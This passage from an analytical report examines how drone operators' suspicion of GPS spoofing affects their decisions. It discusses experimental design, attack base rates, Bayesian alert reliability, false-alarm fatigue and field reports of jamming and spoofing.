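Comparing the first two groups would show what effect suspecting an attacker has beyond that of ordinary doubt. Everyone would get the same training in how to check the map against the camera, so that the first briefing didn't also teach a useful skill. The missions would cover all four combinations of attack or no attack and alert or no alert, with equally difficult terrain and the same number of drones in each.

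The researchers would ask some operators about all three parts of suspicion just before they responded, and leave the others uninterrupted to see whether the questions changed operators' behaviour. They would record when each operator opened the camera, and assess the decision, response time and mission outcome separately. To test whether delay causes the harm, they could repeat the missions with fixed response times.

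They would also have to check that the briefings had the intended effect and that it lasted. In Clare's experiment, a chart with a demanding performance target was supposed to raise participants' expectations, but it frustrated them and lowered their expectations. A warning about hackers could similarly make operators anxious or resigned without making them investigate.

The main analysis should compare operators by the briefing they received, not by how suspicious they said they were. Operators who found a mission confusing would be more likely to report suspicion, so grouping them by reported suspicion would again mix the effect of suspicion with the effect of a difficult mission.

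If the first briefing raised suspicion by 1.5 points more than the second, and the rate of correct decisions by 6 percentage points more, the estimated effect of each point of suspicion would be about 4 percentage points (6/1.5). This estimate assumes that the briefing affects decisions only through suspicion. If it also frightened operators, the estimate would include the effects of fear.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Researchers would need about 350 independent responses in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 per cent in correct responses to missed attacks. If each operator faced four missed attacks and those responses were moderately correlated (.2), they would need about 140 operators per group, or 420 for all three briefings. Few air forces could spare that many drone pilots. Researchers could run the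 full experiment with trained students and then repeat the most important comparison with a smaller group of pilots, though the smaller test would detect only a large difference.

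## Do the results hold when attacks are rare?

An experiment that staged far more attacks than operators meet at work could mislead an air force, even if it isolated the effect of suspicion. Each participant in the Duke experiment dealt with eight spoofed drones in 36 minutes, and a message drew attention to every one. SERC's plan included an attack in half of its scenarios. An operator whose missions are far from any enemy may work for months without meeting an attack.

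The share of missions that include an attack, called the base rate, affects how much an operator should trust an alert and whether a check is worth the time it takes.

### What an alert means

Suppose an automated aid gives an alert in 90 per cent of missions with an attack and in 10 per cent of missions without one. An alert is then much more likely to be correct when attacks are common than when they are rare.

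| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alert | Missed attacks | Correct silences | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

The aid is equally good in both rows, but its alerts are less believable in the second because it can give false alarms in many more attack-free missions.

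Bayes' rule gives these chances directly, by dividing the attacks that produce an alert by all the alerts, and likewise for silence. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of attacks the aid catches and *f* the share of attack-free missions with a false alarm, then:

- chance of attack after an alert = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))
- chance of attack after silence = (1 − *h*)*b* / ((1 − *h*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*))

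An alert from the aid multiplies the odds of an attack by *h*/*f*, which is 9 here, and silence happens to divide them by 9. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 99. They rise to 1 to 11 after an alert and fall to 1 to 891 after silence.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is under way, *s* the share of attacks the check catches, *L* the loss avoided by catching one, and *c* the cost of the check, including the operator's time. The expected loss prevented is *psL*, so the check is worth making when *p* is greater than *c*/(*sL*).

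If a check uses 1 unit of resources, catches 80 per cent of attacks and avoids a loss of 100 units for each attack caught, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above a threshold of 1/(0.8 × 100), or 1.25 per cent. Checking after an alert is then worthwhile at both base rates in the table. Checking without an alert is worthwhile when half of missions include an attack, but not when 1 per cent do.

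With these numbers, Bayes' rule implies that checking after an alert is worthwhile once the base rate of attacks reaches about 0.14 per cent, or one mission in 700, and checking during silence is worthwhile once it reaches about 10 per cent. An operator should therefore ignore alerts when the base rate is below the lower threshold, check only after an alert when it is between the two, and check on every mission when it is above the higher one.

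The threshold falls as the value at risk rises. For a cheap drone with a loss value of 10, the threshold is 12.5 per cent, and at a base rate of 1 per cent even an alert doesn't justify a check. If the loss value is 1,000, the threshold is 0.125 per cent, and checking during silence is almost worthwhile. The threshold may also need to be higher during silence than after an alert, because attacks that evade the aid are probably harder for the operator to see. If a check catches only 20 per cent of them, checking during silence is worthwhile only once about a third of missions include an attack.

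Operators who check an alert can also mistake a healthy drone for a spoofed one. The Duke participants, who caught 78 per cent of attacks and misjudged 16 per cent of false alarms, sent home more than five spoofed drones for every healthy one. With the same accuracy on 1,000 alerts from the aid above at a base rate of 1 per cent, they would send home 65 spoofed drones and 147 healthy ones, because only 83 of the alerts would be genuine.

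If attacks were rare, overall accuracy would hardly change, at about 83 per cent compared with 81 per cent in the experiment, so this measure would not show the difference. The checks would still be worthwhile if the penalty for each needless return were 10, but not if it were 50.

### Which operator does best?

The base rate can also reverse the ranking of operators. In the earlier example, Ann became suspicious in 80 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of normal flights, and Ben in 90 per cent of attacks and 60 per cent of normal flights. Suppose they have no automated aid and make the 80 per cent check whenever they are suspicious. The table shows the losses they avoid over 1,000 missions, minus the cost of their checks.

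| | Attacks in 1% of missions | Attacks in 50% of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 533 | 31,550 |
| Ben | 117 | 35,250 |
| Someone who checks every mission | −200 | 39,000 |

In an experiment with attacks in half of its missions, constant checking would do best, followed by Ben and then Ann. If only 1 per cent of missions included attacks, the order would be reversed. Ann does better than Ben whenever attacks occur in fewer than about 6 per cent of missions.

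Suspicious people thus tend to look better when attacks are frequent, because they have fewer normal flights on which to waste time. Yet Gay and colleagues found that suspicious officers did worse in an experiment where probably about half the scenarios included attacks. If suspicion caused the poor performance, it might well do more harm when attacks are rare. But if hard scenarios caused both the suspicion and the poor performance, the correlation should weaken in the field, where fewer missions would be hard in that way.

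### Alarms that cry wolf

At a base rate of 1 per cent, the operator in the first example should check every alert even though 11 out of 12 are false. People may find it hard to keep doing this. Someone who flies 200 missions a year with that aid would get about 20 false alarms and two correct alerts, and the aid would miss an attack about once every five years.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes the same problem in military and security equipment. In its invented example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner catches 90 of the 100 and gives false alarms for only 5 per cent of the harmless items, but that is still 500 false alarms, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are genuine. Operators therefore see a scanner whose alarms are usually wrong, even though its developers see that it catches 90 per cent of threats.

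Halving the drone aid's false alarms from 10 to 5 per cent of attack-free missions would raise the share of genuine alerts only from 8 to 15 per cent, so most alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the aid's developers would have to reduce false alarms to about 0.9 per cent of attack-free missions.

How developers count false alarms matters too. A cargo scanner checks separate items, but a Sentinel monitors a vehicle continuously. Cazares points out that developers can't count correct silences in a continuous stream without dividing it up arbitrarily, so she recommends counting false alarms per hour or per kilometre. Even if the chance of a false alarm is only 1 per cent in each minute, independently of the others, 45 per cent of hour-long missions will have at least one.

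Cazares warns that operators who get frequent false alarms delay their response, ignore the alarm or switch it off. She cites laboratory studies for the first two responses and press reports of three incidents for the third. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked a warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors; someone had turned off an audible alarm on the ship before the attack. That year, investigators of a fatal train crash near Baltimore found tape around a warning whistle. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles airport silenced an alert after a false alarm, two days before two aircraft narrowly missed each other.

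These incidents show that people disable alarms, but only the Los Angeles case clearly involves a false alarm. In the other two, according to the reports, the problem was the noise. The Illinois experiments, in which student pilots who expected false alarms reacted slowly, are better evidence about drones. None of this shows that operators who ignore alerts have stopped being suspicious. They may have come to distrust the alarm, or may just be tired of it.

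#### Using a second check

Cazares suggests sending whatever the first detector flags to a second, more expensive one. In her example, the second detector checks only the 590 flagged items, of which 15 per cent are threats, compared with 1 per cent of all items. It raises 108 alarms, 88 of them genuine.

An operator who compares the camera with the map after each alert can serve as the second detector. But this arrangement can't recover the 10 threats that the first detector missed, and the second detector misses two more. For drones, it can't catch attacks that trigger no alert, which are the ones that matter most to the view that suspicion protects the mission.

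#### Converting laboratory results

Her article also suggests an easy way to test a detector for rare threats: put threats in half of the test items, then recalculate the results for the real base rate. Doing this for the ground vehicle experiment changes which type of mistake leads to more poor responses. If the counts inferred earlier are right, 25 of 64 responses to missed attacks were poor, compared with 3 of 64 responses to false alarms. Over 10,000 missions with the 90 per cent aid and a base rate of 1 per cent, 10 missed attacks would lead to about four poor responses, and 990 false alarms would lead to about 46.

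Missed attacks would then do more total harm than false alarms only if a poor response to a missed attack did more than about 12 times as much harm as a poor response to a false alarm. This is quite possible when a vehicle could be lost.

The conversion assumes that detection and false-alarm rates stay the same as attacks become rarer. This is reasonable for software with fixed settings but doubtful for people, who learn what to expect and may tire of false alarms.

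### Where interference is common

Jamming drowns out a satellite or radio signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. According to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal, but spoofing is harder to detect and may trigger no warning. An operator whose map has gone blank doesn't need to be suspicious to know something is wrong. A high rate of jamming therefore doesn't show how often a normal-looking map is false, though it may show that someone with transmitters is nearby.

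Drones face both in war zones. Todd Humphreys, who co-wrote *Drone Hack*, says in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GNSS Interference Spills Into Civilian Aviation* that small drones face them routinely. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer describes switching a jammer on and off so that a Russian drone circles until its fuel runs out. For a time, his unit also posed as the drone's operator and sent it a false command to reconnect. The drone dropped its link to the real controller, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. Comparing the camera with the map would not have saved that drone, because the false command did not change its reported position.

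LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), relaying an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reports that Russian jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad push Ukrainian drones off course, sometimes towards Finland and the Baltic states. It does not include the share of flights affected.

Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports an Institute for the Study of War finding that the proportion of Russian drones lost to electronic warfare had reached 45 per cent in late 2024. Electronic warfare includes both jamming and spoofing, so the spoofing rate could be much lower. The figure may also be out of date, since the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that new antennas have made these drones more resistant.

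Outside the fighting, jamming seems to be the more common complaint. According to ERR News' *GPS jamming in Ida-Viru County hampering firefighting work*, jamming at first kept firefighters in north-eastern Estonia from flying their drones above about 35 metres, and police there observe interference with drones every day. In Serbia, BalkanCSD counts at least 25 cases of satellite interference in four years, including jamming and spoofing. In May 2026, interference forced down drones that were filming protests in Belgrade.

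Most of the larger counts concern crewed aircraft. IATA recorded a provisional 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 airline flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. A flight may lose the signal more than once, and a loss can have a cause other than an attack, such as a solar storm. IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing.

Spoofing alone can also be common in some places. Inside GNSS reports that more than 10 per cent of flights in the Delhi region have reported it. If drones there encountered spoofing as often, the base rate would be close to the level at which checking during silence becomes worthwhile in the example. But airliners fly higher and use different receivers, so their rate is only a rough guide.

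These differences make a single average base rate misleading. Suppose an air force flies 98 per cent of its missions in quiet areas, where 0.1 per cent include an attack, and 2 per cent near a front line, where 45 per cent do. Its overall base rate is about 1 per cent, which in the earlier example means checking only after alerts. That policy would be wrong in both places, because a check isn't justified in the quiet areas even after an alert, and is justified near the front even without one.

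The rate also changes over time. The Ukrainian officer told The Kyiv Independent that when Russian engineers change a type of drone, his unit can lose overnight the ability to bring it down. Operators would need recent local reports to know how suspicious to be, since even last month's may be wrong.

### Students, short sessions and low stakes

Experiments differ from operations in more than attack frequency. Many participants were students or other people who did not fly drones for a living, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. Experienced pilots handled falsified navigation better in the Cessna simulator, but years of uneventful flights could also lead an operator to explain away an odd picture.

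The Duke participants supervised drones for 18 minutes at a time, which is too short to show how boredom and habit affect the care someone takes in comparing a map and a camera after months of finding nothing. Fatigue could make operators check less, but experience could make their checks quicker and more accurate.

Simulator participants also have less at stake than operators because they can't lose a real drone. People re-checked an alarm more often in Wiczorek and Meyer's high-risk condition, so laboratory participants may check less than operators would. But operators may also worry about being blamed for abandoning a mission when there was no attack, which would discourage them from acting on a suspicion.

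Warnings probably matter most. Participants who are told that hackers may be at work, as the Convoy Leader students were, can reasonably expect an attack during the session, since researchers have little reason to mention hackers otherwise. The student pilots in the Cessna simulator had no such warning, and they first blamed their instruments. A weekly briefing on spoofing might help operators at first but lose its effect after a year without an attack.

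Researchers could test this by giving several groups of operators the same warning but staging attacks in 50, 10 or 2 per cent of missions, depending on the group. At 2 per cent, operators would face an average of one attack every 50 missions, so the study would take weeks instead of an afternoon.

### Field data that could settle the question

The most basic record would be the number of missions flown in each area and how many involved spoofing, with jamming counted separately. Operators' reports would not be enough, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. IATA considers automatic recording more consistent than crew reports and advises airlines to rule out equipment failure before reporting interference. For drones, analysts could compare the satellite-derived position with the camera recording and motion-sensor data after each flight.

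Commanders would need many flights to learn how often attacks occur and how often they are missed. A unit that has flown 300 missions without an attack still cannot rule out an attack rate of 1 per cent, since there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. At that rate, with an aid that catches 90 per cent of attacks, it would take about 100,000 missions to observe 100 missed attacks. Commanders could get results sooner by staging harmless, unannounced attacks on a few routine flights, as long as they kept them rare enough not to change what operators expect.

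The records should also show when the Sentinel gave an alert, when the operator checked, what prompted the check, and any harm the check did to the mission. To link these data to suspicion, researchers would have to measure suspicion before the operator learned whether there had been an attack.

Air forces could then compare checks prompted by suspicion with scheduled checks. If the benefit of catching an attack is 100 times the burden of a check, checking is worthwhile when more than one check in 100 finds a real attack. This test doesn't require estimating the base rate or how many attacks the checks miss. If suspicious operators' checks during silence found attacks more often than that, suspicion would be protecting the mission. If they did so only when the operator had seen something specific, such as a mismatch between map and camera, the results would favour suspicion that follows evidence.
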